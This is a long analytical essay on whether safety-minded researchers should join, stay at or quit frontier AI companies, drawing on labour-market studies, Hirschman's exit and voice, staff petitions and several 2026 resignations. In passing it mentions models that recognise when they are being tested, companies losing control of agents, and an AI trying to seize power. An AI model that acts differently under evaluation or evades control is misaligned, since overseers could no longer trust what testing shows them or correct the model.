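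The main difficulty in applying this to AI is that researchers disagree about which option does harm, whereas everyone in the laboratory knew. Commenters on *I Would Have Solved Alignment* discussed a 2022 survey by AI Impacts in which the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 5 per cent and the mean 14 per cent, though only 162 people had answered the question. The gap means that some respondents were far more worried than most. In such a group, many of the people who ignore a warning simply don't believe it, and they may be as honest as those who leave.

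So a warning probably puts off people who fear catastrophe more than it puts off conscientious people in general. An honest researcher who thinks catastrophe far-fetched will still report any dangerous ability they find, but may test for such abilities less thoroughly. Losing the more worried researchers may matter a good deal in safety research, but it's a smaller loss than leaving the field to people who lie for money.

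### Pay and reputation

Studies of public service show that a field can attract either more honest or less honest people. Hanna and Wang (2017), in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, found that students in India who cheated on a simple laboratory task were more likely to want government jobs. Cheating on the task also predicted corrupt behaviour among civil servants, so the task seems to measure something that matters at work. Hiring the most able applicants wouldn't have helped, because they were no less prone to corruption on average.

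In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018) found the reverse in Denmark. They asked 862 students of law, economics and political science to guess the roll of a die 40 times. The students reported each guess only after seeing the result, and won money if it matched. Nobody could prove a given report false, but an honest student would guess right about seven times in 40 and would reach ten only 12 per cent of the time. Of the students tested, 73 per cent reported ten or more. From the number of wins, Barfort and colleagues estimated that students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated 36 per cent of the time, and the others 46 per cent.

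Pay seems to explain part of the Danish result. Public administration in Denmark pays less than the private sector, and the students who cheated more also cared more about pay. When Barfort and colleagues asked the students to choose between the sectors at various hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones. Frontier AI companies pay extremely well, so in this respect they are closer to the Danish private sector than to public administration. If people leave after a successful appeal and their departures push up pay, the newcomers will be people who respond to pay, and in Denmark those people were less honest on average.

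A company's reputation can reduce this effect. If safety-minded engineers prefer Anthropic because they think it careful, they may make up more than the 15 per cent of applicants assumed in the example, and its vacancies would do less damage. Someone who describes every AI company as equally immoral could reduce that advantage. In a survey by Schneider and colleagues, participants who later lied in the die game were more willing than the rest to work for firms and industries that other people considered immoral. The researchers suggest that being seen as immoral may have such effects even if a firm does nothing wrong. Condemning AI companies may therefore help to produce the careless workforce that critics warn about.

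None of these studies observed a real labour market after a warning to see who left, who replaced them and how well the replacements did the work. The participants were mostly Swiss, Danish and Indian students, and the stakes in the laboratory were a few francs or kroner. The experiments make it fairly credible that scrupulous people avoid work they consider wrong, even when this makes the result somewhat worse, but they are much weaker evidence of how scrupulous the next applicant to an AI company will be.

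### What happens to the opinions of those who stay

Departures may also change what the remaining staff think. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, proposed a mechanism for this in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), which tries to explain why cults sometimes grow more fanatical after a failed prophecy. When atoms escape from a trap, the fastest leave first and take more than their share of the energy, so the rest become colder on average. Yudkowsky suggested that the most sceptical members of a cult similarly leave first after a shock, which makes the group's average belief more extreme even if no individual changes their mind. The remaining members then hear fewer objections, encourage one another, and may become more extreme themselves.

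If safety-minded researchers restrain their more enthusiastic colleagues, their departure could have the same two effects on an AI company. The first follows from arithmetic alone, as with the fall from 30 to 25 per cent in the worked example. The second occurs only if the remaining colleagues influence one another, and there is little evidence that they do.

One of Yudkowsky's cases came from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book about a group whose leader, Dorothy Martin, predicted a flood and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, the group held its beliefs more firmly after neither arrived. But Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, concluded that Martin recanted, the group dissolved and its efforts to win converts stopped. Yudkowsky's other cases are the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, who reportedly became more fanatical after a scandal about her affair, and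 a mailing list that moved to the left after most of its libertarians quit. These are all anecdotes, and the libertarians' departure would have moved the mailing list's average to the left even if no one else's opinions had changed.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* makes a similar argument about the whole profession. The public and governments listen to leading AI researchers, whose standing comes from having advanced AI. If everyone worried about AI refuses to do such work, the next generation of leading researchers will be people who aren't worried, and they will tell any government considering a pause that there is no need for one. The essay points out that famous AI researchers were the top signatories of a public statement on AI risk that strongly influenced opinion.

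Several commenters disagreed. One thought that researchers outside the companies had more credibility because nobody could suspect them of defending their employer, and gave Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio as examples. The essay's author replied that Russell and Bengio had standing because they had published AI research, the same work that people were now discouraging others from doing. The commenter accepted that this could matter in principle but expected the effect to take decades, by which time it would be too late. Another commenter argued that if many bright people refuse to work on AI capabilities, their refusal itself changes what experts appear to believe.

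Bengio's open letter of October 2026 supports part of each side. He got attention because of his contributions to AI, as the essay would predict, but he didn't need a job at a frontier AI company to keep it. The worry about future experts applies mainly to students, who have no standing yet. It is also somewhat weaker than it was in 2023, because people who expect dangerous AI within a couple of years have little reason to plan for who the leading experts will be in twenty years.

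### Whether the values of staff matter

Even if everything so far is true, the warning could still be harmless if the employer decides how carefully to work and the staff have no say. One reader objected to *Devil's Advocate* on these grounds, arguing that conscientiousness doesn't make people better at producing safe AI, only less willing to produce AI at all. Because the companies exist to produce AI, nobody can act on that unwillingness and keep the job. The reader concluded that keeping conscientious people out doesn't make disaster any more likely.

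The objection is convincing about whether a company builds AI but less so about how, since an employee can accept the general aim and still refuse to sign off on a particular test. How often employees can do that varies by company and job.

Suppose that, in the worked example, three researchers picked at random from the 1,000 review each new model, and that a subtle danger comes to light only if at least one of them is safety-minded. When 30 per cent of the field is safety-minded, none of the three is safety-minded in 34 per cent of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). When the share falls to 25 per cent, this happens in 42 per cent of cases, so the company misses eight more of every 100 such dangers. If it acts on what its reviewers find, that harm could easily outweigh the benefit of the month's delay that the appeal achieved.

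If the executives have instead already fixed the release date and will ignore the reviewers, the company will release the dangerous model whoever reviews it. The fall from 30 to 25 per cent then has no effect on safety. The appeal to quit gains a month if some posts stay empty, and nothing if employers refill them all.

Most companies presumably fall between these extremes, and the example oversimplifies by assuming random selection. Safety-minded people aren't spread evenly across a company. If most of them work on the safety team, an appeal that removes 20 per cent of them may take a fifth of the people who test the models but hardly affect those who train them. Managers also choose reviewers. When the share of careful people falls from 30 to 25 per cent, a manager who wants a careful review can still find them, and one who wants a quick approval could already avoid them.

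*I Would Have Solved Alignment* gives other ways in which values might matter. One, which Alexander pointed out in 2022, is that the companies pay for safety teams and give them the latest models, which they might not do if nobody there was worried. Another is that people who weren't worried would be less interested in reading safety research while they built new models. These effects depend mostly on founders, executives and managers, who decide what to fund. Persuading a student not to take a junior post is unlikely to close a safety team, but persuading a worried person not to found or run a company might leave that company without one.

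Careful staff could also make matters worse. A commenter on the essay compared AI companies with oil companies, which critics say gain public acceptance for new projects by funding carbon capture research. An AI company might point to its safety team in the same way while doing nothing about the danger. If so, removing the team would at least make the company's position clear to outsiders. But this argument holds only if the team achieves nothing, which outsiders usually can't tell.

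*Devil's Advocate* acknowledges that its advice depends on how likely the companies are to succeed. If OpenAI's approach is sure to end in disaster, conscientious people make no difference by joining and should spend their time elsewhere. The essay takes this to be Soares's view. If OpenAI has a good chance, small improvements could matter a great deal. But a good chance isn't enough, because a company that was bound to succeed whoever worked there wouldn't need conscientious people either. They are most valuable at a company whose success is in doubt and whose managers will listen to them. Soares could therefore accept the essay's account of who heeds a warning and who replaces them, and still give a student the opposite advice.

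## What safety-minded employees can change from inside

How much managers listen to careful employees depends partly on what those employees can do if managers ignore them. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation one objects to "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". The selection argument works only if careful employees have an effective voice.

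Hirschman came to the subject through the Nigerian railways, which ran badly even though their customers could send goods by lorry instead. He suggested that this competition, which economists would normally expect to improve the railways, had helped to keep them bad. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, and they were the ones who would have complained loudest if they had been stuck. Public money covered the railways' losses, so the railways could do without these customers and no longer had to deal with their complaints.

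He also thought that voice works better when people can credibly threaten to leave. Suppose a safety team asks for a month's delay that would cost the company $50 million, and losing the team would cost it $80 million. If the managers think there is a 30 per cent chance that the team will quit if they refuse, refusing costs $24 million in expectation, so they refuse. Agreeing is cheaper if the chance is above 62.5 per cent (50 ÷ 80). A team that would never leave doesn't have this kind of leverage, though it may still convince the managers that the delay is right.

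Urging careful people to stay whatever happens makes their threat to leave less credible, and persuading them all to leave means the threat can't be used again. The threat also weakens as AI agents take over research. If agents reduce the cost of losing the team to $40 million, the employer would lose less by letting the team quit than by accepting a $50 million delay.

### Safety work, rules and warnings

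Employees can also have influence without threatening anybody, most directly by doing safety work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explained why he was leaving a grant-making organisation, where he had studied the risks of AI, to help design Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic's model should behave. Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, about two months after he was due to start, but outsiders can't tell how different it would have been without him. Carlsmith acknowledged an argument that such work does little about the worst risks, because an AI that tried to seize power would probably be disobeying its constitution anyway.

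Employees can also argue for internal rules, which may last after they leave, but the managers who adopt a rule can usually repeal it. Anthropic had pledged to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks, and The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) reported in September that the company had removed the pledge. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) describes a change over a longer period. Its author, Shaya Zarkesh, joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a team that built infrastructure for its researchers, and quit in the late summer of 2026. By his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to think it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself, which left anyone who had joined because of the early policy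 working under a very different one.

Someone also has to enforce a rule. In 2024, an Anthropic employee described the company's anonymous reporting line in a discussion on *Habryka's Shortform Feed*, a series of notes by forum administrator Oliver Habryka. Reports that the company had broken its safety policy went by default to the officer in charge of that policy, who was a co-founder. Someone who distrusted the officer could go to the board instead, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. When readers objected, the employee offered to suggest adding another director. The employee also said they would normally raise a concern in a staff channel and felt sure it would be well received. That may be true of most concerns, but a reporting line matters most for complaints about the people in charge.

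If managers won't act, employees can inform outsiders. In the 2024 letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, AI company employees argued that ordinary whistleblower laws don't protect them enough, because those laws cover illegal acts and many of the risks from AI are not yet regulated. The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on 'serious risks' of AI* lists their demands, including an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators and an end to agreements that forbid criticizing the company over risks.

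Pressure over such agreements did produce a result at Anthropic. Habryka claimed that the company had asked at least one employee to promise never to disparage it or reveal the promise. A co-founder replied that Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, had been removing them since 1 June, and would let anyone who had signed one say so. One former employee reported that the company had since released them from the whole agreement. An outsider with private information and former staff who spoke up contributed to this change, as did people inside. Anthropic also gave up little by agreeing, compared with what it would lose by holding back a model.

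### Refusals and collective pressure

Google's staff won a larger concession in 2018. The company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the work, and about a dozen resigned. Nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed for more sensitive military contracts, and the company postponed it. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the Maven contract, then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

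Management had signed the contract and meant to continue, so staff pressure seems to have had a real influence on Google. That influence lasted almost seven years, until Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, but it didn't stop the military from getting the technology, because the Pentagon carried on with other contractors, including Palantir. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* reported that hundreds of the company's AI researchers had signed a new letter asking Pichai to keep Google's AI out of classified defence work.

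The concession also cost Google little, since the Maven contract was initially worth millions of dollars and the company's annual revenue was above $100 billion. A frontier AI company that held back its best model would temporarily give up its main product, so by the earlier calculation its staff would need a much stronger threat.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft had offered to hire them, so they could easily have carried out the threat. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

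This case shows most clearly how much power an AI company's staff can have, but they used it for an end unrelated to safety. They may have weakened a safeguard, since the directors they forced out had a formal duty to put humanity's interests above the company's profits. The employees may have admired Altman, distrusted the board's reasons or feared that the company would collapse. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Their threat was credible because nearly everyone joined it. The safety-minded 30 per cent of researchers in the worked example couldn't make such a threat unless many of their colleagues wanted the same thing.

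In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wrote that each company was under pressure not to slow down alone and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The statement had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, and 1,224 by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Mowshowitz called it the most important open letter in years. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that such agreement was striking in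 an industry with so many bitter rivalries.

The signatories did not ask any company to slow down yet, and their managers had little reason to resist. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement. The statement is therefore not evidence that employees changed their managers' minds, but it may have helped in other ways. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because it helps to "establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. A researcher who privately favours a slowdown may keep quiet for fear of being the only one, and a thousand signatures remove that fear. They also make it harder for a company to tell a government that the people who build AI see no need for a slowdown.

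Anthropic and OpenAI then took several steps that the signatories would have welcomed. Zarkesh reports that Anthropic brought in external evaluators, delayed training its next frontier model and moved many capabilities researchers to safety work. He also reports that OpenAI published closely guarded figures on how quickly its models were improving, which he sees as a step towards a shared way of setting the pace. Unlike an endorsement, these moves required sacrifices. But executives who had signed the statement themselves may have made them without any pressure from employees.

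### Would a union help?

A union might give staff more lasting power than a petition. Scott Alexander proposed in November 2026 that employees of AI companies unionise, and a union could grow out of an existing group such as the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The proposal is only weeks old, so any evidence about its prospects must come from earlier attempts to organise tech workers.

Doctorow (2026), in *JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine's "Against Tech Oligarchy"*, points out that although hardly any tech workers belonged to a union, they had extraordinary power for decades because they were so valuable to their employers. If that is right, the Maven protesters succeeded largely because Google would have found it hard to replace them. Tan and Redwine, who both took part in union drives at tech companies, fear that this advantage is disappearing. In a Jacobin interview, *Tech Workers' Leverage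 Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), they discussed how workers' leverage had eroded in recent years, especially because of AI. Staff therefore have more reason to organise but are in a weaker position to do so. Recent gains have been small. For example, Tech Policy Press reported that after Meta staff objected to a programme that collected data about them, the company agreed to let them pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time.

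Leading AI researchers still have more leverage than most tech workers, as their pay shows, and a union would help them act together. A company can easily ignore one researcher who threatens to quit over a dangerous release, but not fifty. However, American labour law obliges employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, and generally leaves decisions about what to produce to management. A union would also have to represent all its members. Most of OpenAI's staff in 2023 wanted their chief executive back, and a union there would presumably have fought for that. Safety-minded employees would first have to win over their colleagues, which they can also try to do without a union.

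### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith has made an unusually frank case for working inside an AI company. He puts the chance that the technology built by companies like Anthropic destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks no company has an adequate plan for building AI far beyond human ability, and that in a wiser world none would be allowed to try. He joined Anthropic anyway, and answered the main objections to doing so.

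One objection to working at Anthropic is that the company does more harm than good, so nobody should work there. Carlsmith thinks it does more good than harm in expectation. Frontier companies are well placed to study dangerous behaviour in their own models, share what they find, set an example in testing and support regulation, and he considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he admits that this exercise can mislead, because one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of any argument that relies on the company acting well when this would cripple it commercially. That means discounting much of the benefit, since the decisions that matter most for safety are likely to be expensive.

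He adds that the company's overall effect doesn't settle the matter for him. By default, someone who joins an organisation strengthens whatever it does, but one person's work can have the opposite effect, and he knows people at companies he thinks worse than Anthropic whose work seems to him clearly good. This may well be true of particular safety researchers, but it does little to justify recruiting for the company in general, since most recruits would not do safety research.

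Some critics think that people who want governments to restrain AI development should work toward that from outside AI companies, since the companies have strong reasons to resist. Carlsmith supports such restraint, but he thinks that the extra time it provides must be used to learn how to make AI safe, and that companies can help bring it about by sharing credible evidence of danger.

Another objection is that Anthropic already employs too much of the safety talent. If most of the experts work in one place, they may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise the company, and a failure there does more damage. Carlsmith accepts that this is a real drawback and that he is adding to it, because he thinks his particular job is more valuable at Anthropic than anywhere else. This is a reasonable answer for one person whose skills fit one post. If a hundred people gave it, the concentration would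 be much worse, so anyone encouraging others to join has to take the objection more seriously than Carlsmith did.

He negotiated the limits on his speech before he joined Anthropic. The company approves what he publishes about his work there, but he may write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He expects some subtler pressures to remain, such as loyalty to colleagues, confidential information and lack of time. If he can't do roughly as much public writing as he wants, he will treat this as a strong reason to leave. This is the easiest of his answers to test, because anyone can see how much he publishes.

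Colleagues may also distort Carlsmith's views. It helps that he published many of them before he joined, and he plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with Anthropic. He declines to promise that his opinions won't move towards those of its staff, because he may learn things there that ought to change them. That is fair, but if his opinions do change, it will be hard for him or anyone else to tell whether the cause was learning or conformity.

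Readers pressed Carlsmith hardest about money. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, so a decision that puts safety first can cost them money. Carlsmith wrote that he would arrange his finances so he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value. When a commenter asked why he took shares at all, he agreed that refusing them would largely remove the conflict of interest. He accepted them for now, partly to donate and partly for his own security and his family, but said he might give them up later.

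Carlsmith wrote the essay partly to show how limited his endorsement of Anthropic was. People who read it will see those limits, but most people will only learn that a well-known writer on AI risk went to work there. A commenter asked why he had not signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. He replied that he wanted to think more about the requirement of public support, and might still sign.

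Someone encouraging a student to join an AI company can't assume that the student would be in Carlsmith's position. He had a published record of his views, a job that suited him unusually well, and enough standing to negotiate terms for his writing. Someone hired straight from a doctorate will probably have none of these, and a large part of their wealth may soon be in the company's shares.

### How the job may change the person

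Critics of working from inside often say that the company changes its employees more than they change it. The simplest version of this argument concerns money. Suppose a researcher holds $2 million in shares and expects an unwelcome finding to reduce their value by 5 per cent. Reporting it would cost the researcher $100,000, and the evidence is usually ambiguous enough that an honest person could decide it needs another month of study. The company could then learn of the danger too late, even if the researcher never lied.

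An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion of Carlsmith's essay doubted that money had much effect. The employee had never noticed thinking about their shares when arguing inside the company for commercially costly measures. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, so not noticing is poor evidence. The employee admitted to other sources of bias, including a stable, prestigious job, the pleasure of being in the know and reluctance to hurt colleagues' feelings. Another commenter thought that shares probably distort judgement less than having friends and colleagues who all believe the same thing. If so, refusing shares removes only one of the pressures on an employee, and perhaps a minor one.

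Owning shares in the company can occasionally help an employee argue for safety. One commenter suggested that colleagues may find the case for a costly delay more convincing if everybody knows that the employee making it will lose money too. This advantage exists only inside the company, because outsiders can't easily tell which decisions would hurt its share price.

Secrecy affects what outsiders hear rather than what employees think. One former Anthropic employee confirmed in a reply to Habryka that they had signed an agreement that explicitly forbade mentioning its existence. Another, who left in June 2023, was never offered one. Someone who runs a start-up defended the company, saying that two standard severance templates contained both clauses and that a departing employee in such cases usually stands to lose a few weeks' or months' pay. The Anthropic co-founder stressed that the company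 had never made employees' existing shares depend on signing. These are good reasons to think Anthropic meant no harm, but even routine clauses can silence people. When former employees say nothing bad about a company, outsiders can't tell whether they were content or had promised to keep quiet.

Zarkesh describes a pressure that would remain even if employees held no shares and had no secrets to keep. He believes Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company selects for altruistic people. Its staff justify building frontier AI largely by distrusting the companies that would otherwise lead, which gives them a motive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. People who see themselves as altruists also find it very painful to consider that their work may do harm, as Zarkesh says he did. His colleagues were intelligent and well-meaning and shared his biases, so he did not see how much of his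 reasoning was motivated until he had left.

Zarkesh's account is persuasive because it doesn't depend on anyone being greedy or dishonest, and because he gives Anthropic much credit for its research, its work on regulation and its recent sacrifices. But the same doubts apply to people who leave. Zarkesh had given up a job he was proud of, so he too had a motive to conclude that he had chosen well. Over the next three months he had hundreds of conversations with journalists and with people at other companies and in AI safety, who may have influenced him as his colleagues had. His change of mind shows that where people work affects what they believe about AI companies, but not which of his beliefs was right.

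Hirschman thought that some members of a declining organisation fall into a related trap. They find it harder and harder to leave because they believe that only their presence prevents something terrible. His example was American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but stayed in their posts. A safety researcher could similarly reason after each broken promise that the more reckless the company becomes, the more it needs someone careful. This may be correct every time, but a person who relies on it will never find a reason to resign. Global News reported that Mrinank Sharma, when he left Anthropic, wrote of having repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". Halberstadt's advice to announce beforehand what would make one leave is a partial defence, because it sets the standard before colleagues, shares and habit can lower it.

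### Telling influence from its appearance

Nobody can observe what a company would have done without a particular employee. The best evidence of staff influence is a case where management had committed to a plan and then abandoned it after staff objected, as with Google's withdrawal from Maven and Altman's return to OpenAI. The endorsement of *Pacing the Frontier* is weaker evidence, because nobody has shown that the companies ever opposed it.

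How often a safety team gets what it asks for can be a misleading measure of its influence. Suppose a team recommends a delay before 20 releases and gets it eight times. If the engineers were already running late in five of those cases, the team changed only three decisions. A perfect record would be even harder to interpret, because it could mean that managers defer to the team or that the team has learned to ask only for what managers will accept. To distinguish the two, an outsider would need to know what the team wanted before it began to negotiate, which companies rarely publish. External evaluators who work inside a company might be able to record it.

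How much a company gives up in a concession, and how long the concession lasts, also matter. Managers may agree to a new committee or reporting line because it keeps worried employees content, whereas postponing a model gives rivals time to catch up. Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run is therefore better evidence that somebody there takes safety seriously than statements are. Memos or accounts from former staff showing that executives had first planned to go ahead on time would be evidence that employees influenced the decision. Anthropic's pledge to halt development also looked impressive, but the company later removed it.

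Changes in employees' own judgement are easier to study. Before joining a company, researchers could record how likely they think a catastrophe is, how far they trust the company's rivals and what would make them resign. They could answer the same questions every year and again after leaving. Similar people who had turned down offers could answer them too, for comparison. If those who joined came to trust the rivals less than those who had declined did, and changed their minds again soon after leaving, Zarkesh's explanation would look much stronger. Carlsmith's confidence in his future conclusions would look reasonable if employees' opinions changed when new evidence appeared but not when they changed jobs.

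## What public resignations and calls to resign achieve

An employee who has argued for more caution and lost can still leave, and what this achieves depends on how they do it. In a quiet exit, the person takes another job without telling the public anything, so the company loses a careful employee and outsiders learn nothing that might make up for the loss. In an exit with a public warning, the person explains publicly why they left. In a coordinated exit, several people leave together, which puts more pressure on managers and may also produce a new organisation. Anthropic began this way when its founders left OpenAI in 2021, as Huamani (2026) recounts in *'Gambling with our lives'*. That departure added a competitor, which should make people who worry about a race uncomfortable. In an appeal to exit, someone asks other people to leave and need not give up anything themselves.

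### Why a resignation is more believable than a statement

An employee gives up little by warning about the dangers of AI, and the warning may even help the employer. AI companies have often described their own technology as a threat to humanity, and sceptics suspect that they do so to make their products seem all-powerful. Someone who resigns gives up a salary, any shares that have not yet vested (become theirs to keep), and access to colleagues and unreleased models. A person who privately thought the danger imaginary would rarely make that sacrifice, so resigning is what economists call a costly signal.

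Suppose an outsider thinks that 30 per cent of a company's researchers seriously fear a catastrophe. Suppose also that half of these fearful researchers would sign a public statement of concern, as would 20 per cent of the others, because signing is respectable and carries no penalty. About 52 per cent of the signatories would then be fearful (15 of every 29). If 5 per cent of the fearful researchers would resign with a warning, but only 0.2 per cent of the others, 91 per cent of those who resigned this way would be fearful (150 of every 164).

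Resigning is a weaker signal when the person gives up little by leaving. If 1 per cent of the others would also leave with a warning, perhaps to get publicity for a company they are about to start, the figure drops from 91 to 68 per cent. These numbers are invented, and they concern only what the person believes. Making a sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere, but it is evidence of danger only if they knew something outsiders did not.

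### Coxon, Hubinger and Benton

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematics graduate, worked for three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces them in full. Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He wrote that executives who sounded sensible in the press had expressed fear to him privately. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He thought that Anthropic's staff had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

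He was hopeful about agreements between American companies to control the pace, but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities. He ended by asking researchers at the companies whether they should keep working without objecting because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. He was not asking them to resign, since they could call for different conditions and stay.

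Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and staff must stay for six before any shares vest, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He therefore left with no Anthropic shares while the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that, Nolan reported, could approach $2 trillion. His short stay, which critics held against him, makes the sacrifice easier to see, because some of his shares would have vested if he had waited another two months. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he had no obvious financial reason to frighten people about both companies. He did not join a competitor, and AFP reported that he was leaving the industry.

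Coxon's inside knowledge is less impressive than what he gave up. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, and that he worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He also described models that recognise when someone is testing them, but this was already public knowledge. Outsiders therefore learned mainly how people inside the companies think. Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted that Coxon was sincere. But in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), he considered complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing. He thought that living among like-minded colleagues distorts the forecasts of people at these companies, and that human bottlenecks will limit how fast AI can improve itself. Coxon's loss of his shares is not evidence against that view.

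Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, and admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning AI far beyond human ability and was not clearly on track to find one. He rated the risk from current models as low. Samuel Marks, who leads another team at Anthropic, added in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

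Hubinger did not resign and presumably still had a financial interest in the company, so the suspicion that talk of danger is really marketing applies more to him than to Coxon. But a company that wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to announce that it had no plan. Like a resignation, an admission that could harm the speaker's own employer is evidence of sincerity, so people who stay can also give believable warnings.

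Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, presents Coxon and Hubinger as responding differently to the same problem. Everyone involved seems to believe in the danger, but each thinks that stopping alone would give the lead to whoever worries least about it. Coxon decided this was not a good enough reason to keep working, while Hubinger decided it was.

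Coxon and Hubinger also helped each other. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) argues that Coxon's posts reached so many people because colleagues confirmed them, which turned one man's claim into a disclosure. The confirmation came too soon after the resignation for anyone to separate their effects on the audience. Still, Hubinger gave his estimate in reply to Coxon, and no senior researcher could have confirmed the claim from the inside if all the worried ones had already left. Someone who wants insiders to alarm the public therefore has a reason to hope that a few leave and others stay.

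Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, before Coxon resigned, and was moving to the evaluator METR. Coxon's posts prompted him to explain his departure sooner than he had planned. He described former colleagues who felt they could either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. He thought even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, and that the technical tools for doing so could be built. Companies lacked the political will to do it. They also lacked legal protection, because competitors who agree to restrain themselves may break antitrust law.

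Benton chose METR because he doubted that the political will would appear while outsiders could not see what the companies were doing. He warned that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their models were improving, report accidents and near misses, and submit to independent assessment.

Anthropic lost a safety researcher when he moved, but the field did not. The field may even have gained if, as one commenter on Halberstadt's post believed, METR has more trouble than the companies finding good people. But former employees at an evaluator can't make a company provide what they know to ask for. METR depends on the companies for access and, as Anthropic's redactions in October showed, for permission to publish what it finds.

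### Bengio's appeal

Neither Coxon nor Benton told other people to quit. Yoshua Bengio did so on 8 October, in a letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Recent incidents show that the companies cannot control their AI agents, and no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable.
2. Safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model.
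3. Executives are unlikely to stop, because they face pressure from shareholders and believe that they must beat China and one another.
4. Governments are not on track to regulate AI sufficiently in time.
5. Organisations outside the race are working on AI that would stay under human control, but they lack time and people.
6. Therefore, employees who truly put safety first should leave the frontier AI companies and help.

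Bengio began by admitting that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, and that he changed his mind only after ChatGPT came out. He said he was not judging those who stay, and granted that they have real reasons, above all access to far more information and resources than the public has. In January, Fortune (2026) had reported him saying that leaders at the major companies often shared his concerns, but that OpenAI and Anthropic believed they had to remain at the frontier to do anything positive with AI.

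The second step is open to doubt, because safety work can make a model less dangerous without delaying its release. The third and fourth steps, even if true, don't show that leaving would help. If executives will carry on regardless of what their staff think, they will presumably do so after some staff leave. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fifth step, that careful people can do more good elsewhere.

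Bengio has an interest in that step because he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. When it launched, LawZero (2025) announced that it was assembling a team of researchers. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported that its funding from the Canadian and German governments was CAN$300 million. In the letter, he described LawZero's work, mentioned a plan to secure billions more, and told readers that it needed people like them. He was asking people to leave jobs at the companies while recruiting for his own organisation. He did so openly, and he has no shares to profit from because LawZero is a nonprofit. But he has "never been more confident" in the project, so he is not the best judge of whether a researcher would achieve more there than on a safety team at Anthropic.

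LawZero can also hire only a limited number of people. If it spent CAN$1 million a year on each researcher, including computing power, its CAN$300 million would support 60 people for five years. Suppose 200 safety-minded researchers answered the appeal, LawZero hired 60, and METR and similar groups hired another 60. The other 80 would have to leave safety research or look for work at another AI company. The appeal is also addressed specifically to people who "prioritize safety," which is why objections like Alexander's apply to it so directly. That objection would be much weaker if each person found a useful job before resigning, as Benton did.

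### What followed, and what caused it

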